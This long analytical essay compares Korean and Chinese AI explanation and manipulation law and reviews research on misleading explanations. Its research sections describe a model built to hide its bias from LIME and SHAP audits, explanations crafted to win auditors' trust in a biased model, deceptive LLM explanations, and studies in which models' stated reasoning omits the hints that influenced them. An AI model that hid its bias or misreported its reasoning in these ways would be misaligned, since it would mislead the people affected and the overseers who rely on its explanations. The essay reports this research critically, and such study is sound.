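The third item is unusual, since neither American rules on credit notices nor the EU's credit directive requires it. It could help a newcomer whose entire credit history is abroad, because it would show her that the model was not trained on data about people like her. But the main criteria alone would not show the applicant how much each one counted, and neither would the list of factors suggested by the drafters of the Council of Europe's treaty.

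Operators must give these explanations only as far as is technically feasible, a condition similar to the OECD's "where feasible and useful". The Korean condition is somewhat stricter because it covers only technical obstacles, so an operator could not easily use cost as an excuse. Translations differ on what the condition applies to. Park's version applies it to explaining the final results, while *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), applies it to the whole plan. Under Park's version, a company that cannot say why its neural network produced a score of 54 would still have to state the main criteria, whereas under FPF's it might be able to omit those too.

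Park objects that one clause cannot suit every kind of high-impact AI. A person refused a loan needs to know the criteria for the decision, but railway passengers would learn more from safety standards, test methods and records of past incidents.

### A law that protects the bank

The larger problem for the applicant is who receives the explanation. The act protects "users", whom it defines as people or organisations that receive AI products or services. It distinguishes them from "affected persons". The ministry treats a company that buys an AI system for its own work as a user, so if the bank buys its credit model, the roles compare as follows:

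| Party | Role under the EU's AI Act | Role under the Korean act, as the ministry reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Company that develops the model | Provider, with the main duties | Operator, with duties to the bank |
| Company that resells it | Distributor, with lighter duties | Operator, with duties to the bank |
| Bank | Deployer, with duties to the applicant | User, whom the act protects |
| Applicant | Affected person, whom the act protects | Affected person, largely without protection |

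Under the guidelines, the developer prepares the grounds for the results and the overview of the data, and whoever supplies the product to users carries out the explanation plan. This could produce only a manual for the loan officer, with no explanation for the loan applicant. The European group's self-assessment questions and IEEE's transparency standard have a similar gap, but here it appears in a binding law.

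The act does mention the applicant in its general principles. According to a summary by NYCU, a university in Taiwan, affected persons should receive clear and meaningful explanations of the main criteria and principles behind a decision, where this is technically and reasonably possible. The principle does not specify who must answer the applicant or by when, so it is closer to the 2020 ethics standards than to the right in the GDPR.

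The ministry narrowed the duties because it feared burdening every industry that uses AI. Park accepts that the ministry's reading reduced the burden, but he thinks it is a mistake to make developers protect large companies, which can protect themselves by contract. He compares AI with pollution and points out that environmental law protects everyone a product may harm, not only its buyers.

The guidelines also recommend that operators consider affected persons, though Park finds no clear basis for this in the act. The guidelines do not bind the courts. The act describes one type of operator as offering products or services "by use of" AI that someone else developed, and Park argues that this fits a bank better than a software reseller. If a judge agreed, the bank would have to write its own explanation plan, but the act would still define the people it protects as users. A presidential council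 on AI strategy has called for amendments to correct such flaws.

### Small fines and a grace period

The act's penalties are weak. According to FPF, the ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won, about $21,000, for ignoring an order to correct a violation, failing to give a required notice or, if the company is foreign, failing to appoint a local representative. A company with a useless explanation plan would therefore normally receive an order first and be fined only if it disobeyed.

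The ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year after the act's start. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government briefing for exporters, lists loss of life and human rights violations among the exceptions. An applicant who could show discrimination might ask the ministry to treat his case as an exception, but he would need evidence about how the model scores other people, which an investigation is supposed to provide. The duties already apply, and Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend them.

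### Older laws that help the applicant more

The applicant has a better claim under South Korea's Credit Information Act, which has given borrowers a right to explanations since August 2020. He can ask the bank whether it evaluated him automatically and, if so, request the result, the main criteria and an outline of the information it used. He can also submit information in his favour, have mistakes corrected and ask for a new evaluation.

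The outline would let the applicant spot someone else's debts in his file. The right depends on whether software carried out the evaluation without staff, so the bank could not avoid it by having an officer approve the result.

Other people can turn to Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025), a paper on AI in social security, presents this provision as the way South Korea protects people's right to know about AI's use of their data. They can request an explanation of a fully automated decision and refuse such a decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties, with exceptions such as decisions needed for a contract. A job seeker could use the provision if nobody at the company read his application. The family probably could not, because Article 37-2 excludes automatic decisions by administrative agencies.

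### No Korean ban on manipulative AI

The AI Basic Act does not prohibit any uses of AI. Its notice duties would require the company to tell the shopper that she was talking to a machine, which she already knew. The enforcement decree lets a company put this notice in the terms of use, on packaging or in a manual, where it is easy to overlook.

Civil society groups had asked for bans like the EU's. APC (2025), an international digital rights network, lists weak remedies for affected persons and the lack of such bans among the main disputes over the act. Supporters of the lighter approach worry that a broad AI law would duplicate existing rules for each industry.

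In the shopper's case, the existing rules are in consumer law. Since February 2025 South Korea's e-commerce law has banned six deceptive designs:

- raising a subscription's price or starting to charge for it without proper consent
- showing the full price only in stages
- selecting paid options in advance
- making one choice look more important than another
- obstructing cancellation
- pressing customers repeatedly to change their minds

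This list gives companies clear instructions, but none of the six covers a truthful message that a shop sends when a customer is tired.

Members of parliament proposed nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would extend the high-impact category to software that assigns work and manages staff. Others deal with security, AI agents, training data, labels and the protection of children. None of the bills in that report would ban manipulation or give refused applicants a right to an explanation.

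### China's ethical norms of 2021

In September 2021 an expert committee under China's science ministry published ethical norms for AI. The committee called for AI that is transparent, explainable and understandable, and asked suppliers to tell users when a product uses AI and what its limits are. Under the norms, people should be able to decline an AI service, leave a conversation with it at any time and keep full power to make their own decisions.

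The norms are soft law, and they emphasize a person's freedom to leave more than the Korean standards do. That freedom would help the shopper only if she had a reason to leave. China's right to an explanation comes from the Personal Information Protection Law, which the legislature passed five weeks before the norms appeared.

### Article 24 of the data protection law

The law took effect on 1 November 2021. Article 24 requires organisations that make automated decisions with personal data to be transparent and to treat people fairly. If such a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can require an explanation and can refuse a decision made by automation alone.

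The article fits the applicant's case well because the law's definition of automated decision-making refers to analysing a person's credit status. The word "alone" appears in the right to refuse but not in the right to an explanation, so he could argue that the bank owes him an explanation even if an officer took part. The GDPR does not clearly give him that right. Unlike the GDPR, the article makes no exception for decisions needed for a contract. If the bank rejects his request, he can sue.

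Article 24 does not specify what an explanation must contain. The bank might send the applicant one sentence about his income, debt and time in the job, and he would have to persuade a court that this was too little. The article's wording sets no standard like the one the EU's highest court derived from the GDPR.

The same article also covers marketing. A business that uses automated decisions to send someone advertising must also offer a version that does not rely on personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. The shopper would not have to prove that the message harmed her. But she probably could not require an explanation of it, because a message about a €300 tracker is unlikely to count as a decision with a major effect on her.

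### Recommendation algorithms

Four Chinese agencies added detailed rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI law for the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), lists online shopping, news feeds, short videos and search results among the services covered.

Several of these rules bear on the shopper's case:

| Rule | What it could mean for the shopper |
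|---|---|
| Services must explain the basic logic of their recommendations | The shop says that it uses earlier conversations |
| Users can switch off personalisation | The assistant stops using her profile |
| Users can select or delete the labels attached to them | She removes "worried about health" |
| Services may not charge unreasonably different prices based on habits or preferences | The shop may not charge her €300 and others €250 because she buys readily |
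| Services may not set up algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending | The shop may not train its assistant to make her buy more than she can afford |

The labels are the most informative item. She would learn from a general description of the algorithm that the shop uses conversations, but a label such as "buys late at night after a bad day" would show her how the shop planned to influence her. The shop could make the disclosure less informative by using a bland label such as "evening customer", or by storing her habits in a neural network without readable labels.

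Unlike the EU's prohibition, the ban on encouraging addiction or overspending does not require significant harm. It is also vague, because the rules give no amount at which spending becomes excessive. Buying one tracker that the customer can return is probably not excessive. The usual maximum fine under the rules is 100,000 yuan, roughly $14,000, which a large shop could treat as a minor expense. The data protection law allows much higher fines for serious violations, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

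### AI companions

On 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules on AI that imitates people and interacts with them emotionally. It issued the final rules with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

The draft addressed emotional manipulation in unusual detail. It barred providers from aiming to replace users' social lives, control their minds or make them dependent. It also prohibited emotional manipulation that damages a person's dignity or mental health, and the use of manipulative algorithms, misleading information or emotional traps to lead people into unreasonable decisions. If an AI companion told a lonely man every evening that it would miss him, and then that it would feel closer to him if he bought the premium version, that would clearly be an emotional trap, even if none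 of this was a checkable lie about the product.

The draft also required providers to remind users that they were not talking to a human, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and make it easy to leave. Providers had to watch for signs of dependence and have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide.

The agencies changed the scope of the text before adopting it, among other changes. The draft covered emotional interaction through text, images, sound or video. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026), written for Han Kun, suggested that "emotional interaction", a central term, might need a clearer definition. The final rules cover services that imitate a natural person's character, thinking and way of communicating in *continuous* emotional interaction, according to the translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A travel chatbot that apologizes once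 for a cancelled flight would presumably not be covered.

*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) interprets the final rules as the first in China to treat "anthropomorphic inducement", roughly a system's use of its human-like qualities to influence people, as the main danger. Providers must assess a service's safety and report to the authorities before launching it, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Latham & Watkins also report that separate rules from spring 2026 add an ethics review by outside experts for certain high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health.

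Whether the final rules cover the shop's assistant depends on its design. If it has a name and a personality and regularly comforts the shopper, she could argue that the rules cover it as a companion, even though it also sells things. If it only answers questions and recommends products, she has to rely on the rules for algorithms.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) welcome the rules but find the definitions imprecise and the test for who is vulnerable too simple. They propose that regulators also consider a person's mental state. That might protect an anxious adult like the shopper, whom the European Commission's guidelines on vulnerable groups probably leave out. They also propose separate duties for companies that offer a companion directly and companies that supply the technology behind it.

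### Protection from manipulation and control of information

The Chinese rules that protect users also help the state control what they read. Article 4 of the measures on generative AI, reprinted in C-CSA's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids them to generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image. The draft rules on companions also banned content that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activities, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). A companion that changes the topic to avoid a banned subject therefore complies with the law, even if the user never learns why.

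Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2023 that information control was a central goal of China's rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The duty to register algorithms supports his argument, because it depends on whether a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, not on whether it can harm consumers. Providers of these services have to describe their algorithms in more detail to the authorities than to users.

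Chinese authorities present the two aims as compatible. *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), published by the state newspaper Economic Information Daily, lists national security, the public interest and individual rights together as purposes of the companion rules. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says the draft aims to keep AI from alienating people's emotions or distorting their understanding. 董 and 汪 justify the rules by citing safety incidents and the risk of emotional dependence, but accept that AI companions can meet a real need for company.

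These reasons are credible for many of the rules. Bans on price discrimination and on trapping lonely users do little to protect the government from criticism, and consumer groups in Europe want similar bans. But the rules protect people's independence mainly from companies. If a news app quietly favours official opinions because the law requires it to promote mainstream values, readers cannot use the companion rules or the ban on addictive algorithms to object. The Council of Europe's ministers, by contrast, linked protection from manipulation to the right to form one's own opinions.

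### Where explanation and manipulation meet

South Korea regulates explanations through the AI Basic Act and its credit and data protection laws, and deceptive designs through its e-commerce law. The AI Basic Act does not require a shop to explain why it contacted a customer at one in the morning, and failing to explain does not count as a deceptive design under the e-commerce law. This separation does little harm to the loan applicant, who mainly needs reasons and a way to correct his file.

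China connects its rules on explanation and manipulation more closely than South Korea does. Article 24 covers both explanations and personalised marketing, and the algorithm rules require services to tell users about recommendations, let them turn recommendations off, and not encourage overspending. Unlike an explanation, the off switch lets the shopper escape the targeting without understanding how it works, but she has to look for it first. The shop can meet its duty to explain by describing its recommendations in general terms on a settings page. It does not have to tell her in the message that it chose the hour because she was tired.

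## Whether explanations inform people or mislead them

South Korea's explanation plans, the OECD's "meaningful information" and the EU's right to an explanation all rest on the assumption that people who receive an explanation will understand the system better and can therefore contest its decisions or make their own choices. Researchers have been testing this assumption since before most of the binding rules existed, and their results are mixed.

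### Experiments from 2019 to 2022

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested a prototype meal recommendation app with 30 people in a laboratory. One group received no explanations, one received real ones, and one received "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content. An example would be "We recommend this dish because our system selected it." The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones.

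The groups were too small to show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well. But the result fits a 1978 experiment in which Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. For five pages, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94% when given a real reason. For twenty pages, 24% agreed when given either no reason or the empty one, and 42% when given a real one. People seem to examine reasons more closely when more is at stake. The refused loan applicant would probably notice an empty explanation, but someone browsing product recommendations might not.

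Real explanations can also mislead. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave more than 1,500 online participants an AI adviser that was about as accurate as they were. The participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from an American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words. Explanations did not improve people's results more than the advice alone did, but they made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. This is a problem for laws that rely on human review, because a loan officer, for example, protects the applicant only by sometimes disagreeing with the software.

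Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani (2020), in *"How do I fool you?"*, tested whether a misleading explanation could lead people to trust an untrustworthy model. They deliberately built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then constructed an explanation that matched nearly all of its decisions but mentioned neither. The explanation relied instead on features correlated with them, as postcodes often are with race. An auditor who checked only how often the explanation agreed with the model would have approved it. Among 47 people with legal training, those who saw the misleading explanation were almost ten times as likely to trust the model as those who saw an explanation that named race and gender.

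In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) hid a model's bias from explanation software. The attribution methods LIME and SHAP test a model on altered versions of a person's file. Many of these versions are unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such files, and their system discriminated only when a file looked real.

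One dataset in the experiment covered 1,000 German loan applicants. The system decided real cases by gender alone, but LIME attributed its decisions to the size of the repayments relative to income. SHAP was somewhat harder to manipulate. A bank would have to set up such a deception deliberately, so the experiment does not suggest that most attributions hide discrimination, but it does mean that an attribution cannot prove there is none. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, an explanation offered as proof of fairness may be "evidence only that the explanation was generated".

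Even an honest bank has to choose a method for explaining its decisions. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists and compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, in what order, and whether an input had raised or lowered the result. The practitioners had no agreed way to resolve these conflicts and mostly used personal rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they knew.

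### What later research added

A larger analysis supports Bansal's finding that explanations add little on average. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) analyzed 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

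Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) asked people to guess someone's occupation from a short biography with the help of AI. When the explanation highlighted words plainly linked to gender, participants overruled the AI more often, which countered some stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they followed the AI even where it made stereotyped mistakes. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell right advice from wrong.

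Researchers have also learned more about why attribution methods disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to choices that users of the method never state. One such choice is the point of comparison, which determined whether the loan applicant's job history or his debts seemed to matter most. Other failures arise when a method has to evaluate unrealistic inputs, or when readers interpret an attribution as cause and effect.

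*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared explanation methods on artificial data and two public datasets, one of them about credit, and found that no method was best in all conditions. It warns that choosing a method by reputation can produce explanations that sound plausible but are inaccurate. In tests with watermarks, *Feature salience* (2026) found that attributions depended far more on low-level properties of the input than on anything the model had learned. That result may not apply to a loan file with a few columns of numbers, but it is a serious problem for medical scans.

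The people who use these tools report similar difficulties. In a survey of researchers and practitioners for *Position* (2026), 23.5% said they did not know which explanation method to choose, and 26.5% were unsure how to set it up. The most common complaint, at 44.1%, was difficulty understanding the results or explaining them to end users, whom the guidelines are meant to serve.

### When the system writes its own explanation

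A language model can answer "why?" in fluent prose without any attribution software. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (2025), Valdemar Danry, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how such explanations affect people's beliefs. In their online experiment, 589 participants judged true and false news headlines, producing 11,780 observations, or 20 per person.

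Some participants saw only an AI's label of a headline as true or false. Others also saw an explanation, which was either honest or deceptive, meaning that it gave reasons for the wrong answer. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also strengthened belief in false headlines, and weakened belief in true ones, more than a wrong label alone. People were less convinced by explanations whose conclusions did not follow from their premises, but noticing bad logic did not protect them from valid arguments that started from an invented fact.

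The experiment was about headlines, and the deception consisted of false claims, whereas everything the assistant told the tired shopper was true. Still, the result counts against the hope that adding reasons to a message makes it easier to resist. If the reasons support the wrong conclusion, they may influence her more than a bare "Buy this tracker" would.

Danry's explanations were deceptive because the researchers asked for deception, but a model's account of its own reasoning can also be unfaithful without such a request. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions. In a second test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. The models' explanations justified the wrong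 answers with reasons about the subject matter. Only one of 426 explanations supporting such answers mentioned what had influenced the model.

Later "reasoning" models write out long chains of steps before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether these steps reveal what influenced the answer. They asked the same multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. If the model switched to C only when the hint was there, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers cannot assume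 that a more detailed explanation is more faithful.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a simpler example, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

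How often models give unfaithful explanations in ordinary use depends on the model and the test. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter, and looked for models that systematically gave the same answer to both and argued for each. They found this in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The same Claude model looks poor on the test by Chen and colleagues, who planted an influence and so knew what a truthful explanation had to include. Arcuschin's test can detect only unfaithful explanations that lead to a contradiction.

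The shopper's assistant is closer to the planted-hint case. If the shop has instructed it to favour late-night sales, its answer to "why?" may leave out that instruction. The omission would violate NIST's principle of explanation accuracy, but IEEE's check for a "why" function would not reveal it.

### Three papers on the law's dependence on explanations

*The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, November 2026) brings together three papers from that year and argues that an AI system's explanation can satisfy European law and still be almost useless to the person who receives it. The essay starts from the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which requires explanations that let people challenge a decision. The three papers examine whether existing tools can produce such explanations.

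According to SmarterArticles, the main finding of a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber is that most of the academic literature that is supposed to connect law with explainable AI does not do so.

In an earlier paper, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, the same three researchers and others (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) start from 12 properties that an explanation can have, add five for the process around it, and work out which of them each area of European law requires. A company director who relies on an AI forecast has to be able to check that it is plausible, a refused borrower needs reasons for that one decision, and a product safety authority needs an account of the whole model. They conclude that no existing method fully meets these needs, mainly because most do not guarantee that their explanations are correct or indicate how likely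 they are to be.

Using several explanation methods can help, since agreement between them is some evidence that they are right. But Fresz and colleagues note that there is no established way to choose between them when they disagree. The data scientists in Krishna's study had the same problem two years earlier. Fresz and colleagues also distinguish correctness from coherence, or agreement with what the reader already believes. A rejected loan applicant may accept the explanation "Your debts were too high" because he already believes that banks avoid lending to people with large debts, even if his debts had little to do with the refusal.

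Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that technical explanations in consumer credit create a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender complies with transparency rules on paper and the customer gains nothing. Attribution tools were made to help developers improve models, and surveys suggest that banks mostly use them that way. In earlier studies, including some of Górski's own, lawyers who saw the tools' output were unsure how to interpret the passages highlighted as important.

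Górski's remedy is "justifiable AI". He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. A judge may reach a verdict partly by intuition, and nobody asks to see which of her neurons fired. The parties are entitled to a judgment that sets out the facts, the law and an argument leading from one to the other. Górski wants lenders to do the same. Instead of "debt contributed −6 points", the bank might write:

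- "Your credit record shows debts of €12,000 and an income of €30,000."
- "The law requires us to assess whether you can repay."
- "After your existing repayments, you would have €150 a month left for this loan, and it costs €240."

The applicant can dispute every line of this by saying that the debts belong to someone else, that the bank has misunderstood its duty, or that the sum is wrong.

But a justification can also misrepresent why a decision was made. If a neural network rejected the applicant because of a pattern in his postcode, a bank employee could still write the three sentences above, and they might all be true. Lakkaraju and Bastani's participants trusted a biased model for much the same reason. The comparison with judges works better when a person has weighed the case, because the written reasons then bind the court that gives them and a higher court can overturn them. For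 a bank's letter to work similarly, the bank would have to treat its stated reasons as the real basis of the decision and approve the loan if they turned out to be mistaken.

Several other papers support Górski's diagnosis. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars explanations of automated decisions, then questioned and interviewed them. The scholars found the explanations hard to understand, lacking in information and poorly suited to exercising legal rights. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) had already doubted that such explanations could serve the purposes for which the law makes officials give reasons. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) calls rights to explanation reassuring but misleading, because lawyers expect causes and justifications while most machine-learning models offer only statistical associations. It would still keep explanations as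 an aid to auditing.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is more hopeful. It translates the AI Act's provisions into requirements for faithfulness, robustness and manageable complexity, and ranks explanation methods against them. Such a ranking could help a bank avoid the worst methods, but even the best-ranked one might not tell a rejected applicant whether the decision was a mistake.

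### Why an attribution cannot show that a decision was wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestation. A person seeking recourse accepts the decision and changes their circumstances, for example by paying off debts, while a person contesting the decision argues that it was wrong from the start.

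They define "wrong" by the decision-maker's own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot know who will, so it aims to lend if the chance of repayment, given the applicant's true circumstances, is above some threshold. A refusal is "epistemically" incorrect, meaning incorrect given what could be known, if the true chance was above the threshold. It is "normatively" incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. The bank cannot directly see the true chance or whether the applicant would have repaid, so it relies on a model's estimate of the chance, based on the information in its file.

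Suppose the bank has replaced its points formula with a neural network and lends if the estimated chance of repayment is above 80%. The applicant earns €30,000. The invented figures below compare him with two people who are identical except for income:

| Yearly income | True chance of repayment | Model's estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | 70% | 78% | Refused, correctly |
| €30,000 (the applicant) | 72% | 72% | Refused, correctly |
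| €32,000 | 74% | 70% | Refused, correctly |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. LIME varies the income on the applicant's file, reads the model's estimates and fits a straight line through them. Here the line falls by 2 percentage points for every extra €1,000.
2. The bank tells him that, for people like him, a higher income lowers the estimate.
3. He objects that earning more cannot make someone less likely to repay. Assume that he is right.
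4. The model must then be wrong somewhere near him, because its estimates fall where the true chances rise.
5. The falling line does not show where the errors are. In the table they are at €28,000 and €32,000, and the estimate for the applicant himself is exactly right.
6. The bank can therefore admit that its model is flawed and still uphold the refusal.

Step 4 needs a condition, since a badly fitted line might slope downwards even if the model doesn't. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the step holds if the average squared gap between the line and the model is smaller than the variance of w·x, where w is the slope and x the varied income. In the example these values are 0.9 and 10.7, so the condition is met. The conclusion is still only that the model is inaccurate somewhere nearby, which is true of most models.

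The proof works because the software only queries the model about the recorded file. It has no information about whether the file describes the applicant's real situation or how people in that situation repay their loans, and whether the decision was right depends on both.

A counterfactual has the same weakness. Suppose the applicant learns that he would have received the loan with €200 less debt, and argues that he and someone with that much less debt deserve the same answer. If he is right, the bank has misjudged one of them, but its mistake might be approving the other person. A small difference can also justify different decisions, as when one applicant is 17 and the other 18. The third method in the proofs, Anchors, looks for conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer, such as "less than two years in the job". If the applicant doesn't consider these conditions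 a sufficient reason for the decision, he again learns only that the model is wrong about him or someone similar.

SmarterArticles sums this up by saying that popular methods cannot reveal whether a decision about you was wrong. That is fair for errors of prediction. But an attribution can be more useful for challenging the bank's standards themselves, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside. If a faithful attribution showed that the applicant's ethnicity lowered his estimate, he would have grounds for a discrimination claim no matter how accurate the estimate was.

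An attribution may also help him by accident if it includes a wrong figure from his file, but a plain copy of the file would show him the same error. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly considers counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would oblige a bank to reconsider if it took its own standards seriously.

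One is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a model starts from, and different choices can produce a model that is just as accurate overall but treats some people differently. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 62 refuse the applicant while 38 accept him. If he ought to get the loan, 62 of them are wrong, and if he ought to be refused, 38 are. So a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 38% chance of being wrong about him. This assumes that his file is accurate and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used. If 99 of the 100 refused him, he would learn that this argument is hopeless.

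The second kind is wrong data. The applicant needs to see the file and find out whether the error mattered. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest "what-if" access, which would let him enter €4,000 of debt instead of €12,000 and see the new result. Under the original points formula, his score would rise from 54 to 66, and he could demand the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* also proposes letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. The limit protects the bank's trade secrets. A yes-or-no answer would reveal less than an exact score and would be enough for the applicant.

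The third kind is evidence that the model has no input for, so an explanation of the model would not include it. If software flags a student's essay as cheating, she can produce dated drafts. The applicant might show a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. Someone at the bank has to read the contract and have the power to change the result, as UNESCO's recommendation and the EU's credit directive call for.

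### When explanations help

Explanations have improved decisions in several experiments, usually where people could check them against something they could see or already knew. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Julian Senoner and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with electronics factory employees who looked for defective products and radiologists who looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Some saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. The heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points across 9,600 factory assessments and by 4.7 points across 5,650 X-ray assessments. An expert who sees that the heatmap highlights a speck of dust can overrule the AI at once. The refused applicant can't check his explanation this way, because nothing he can look at would confirm that a year in a job deserves only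 two points.

Whether people check an AI's answer also depends on how much effort it takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) report five studies in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. People caught more of the AI's mistakes when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer quick to check. When checking the explanation took as much work as solving the maze, they tended not to do it. Higher pay for correct answers also made them more careful.

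In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) varied when 199 participants saw an AI's advice on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide for themselves first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. They also liked these designs less, so a company that judges designs by customer satisfaction will probably drop them. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), a review of how systems present their explanations, stresses interactivity, such as the chance to ask follow-up questions, and adaptation to different users. It also notes that designers often treat presentation as an afterthought.

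Language models can correct beliefs as well as distort them. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied to the specific evidence each person gave. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true. Regulators worry about this kind of system, which is tireless and adapts its arguments to one person. However, the participants knew they were talking to an AI and could check its arguments.

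The evidence on free choice is less encouraging. In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues showed 40 Facebook users how an algorithm selected their news feed, and more than half had not known the algorithm existed. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, reports that the users were just as satisfied with Facebook afterwards, but became more active and felt more in control. Feeling in control is a poor measure of autonomy, however, because Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found that settings for adjusting a social media feed raised people's satisfaction whether or not the settings did anything. If a law gives shoppers an off switch for personalisation, someone therefore needs to test that it works, because shoppers may be unable to tell.

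Few experiments have measured whether explanations help people contest decisions. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge imaginary loan decisions. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and the option to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human supervision had no detectable effect. These findings concern perceived fairness, which a well-written letter could improve even at a badly run bank.

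*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release about research at University College Dublin, reports that explaining how the AI reached its result raised trust in unfavourable rulings and made people less inclined to appeal. This is useful when it prevents pointless appeals against correct rulings, but harmful when it deters people from getting a wrong ruling corrected. A bank could test its own explanations by sending them to half of the applicants it refuses and later reviewing all the files to see which refusals were mistakes. Good explanations should lead to more appeals from applicants refused by mistake and fewer from the rest.
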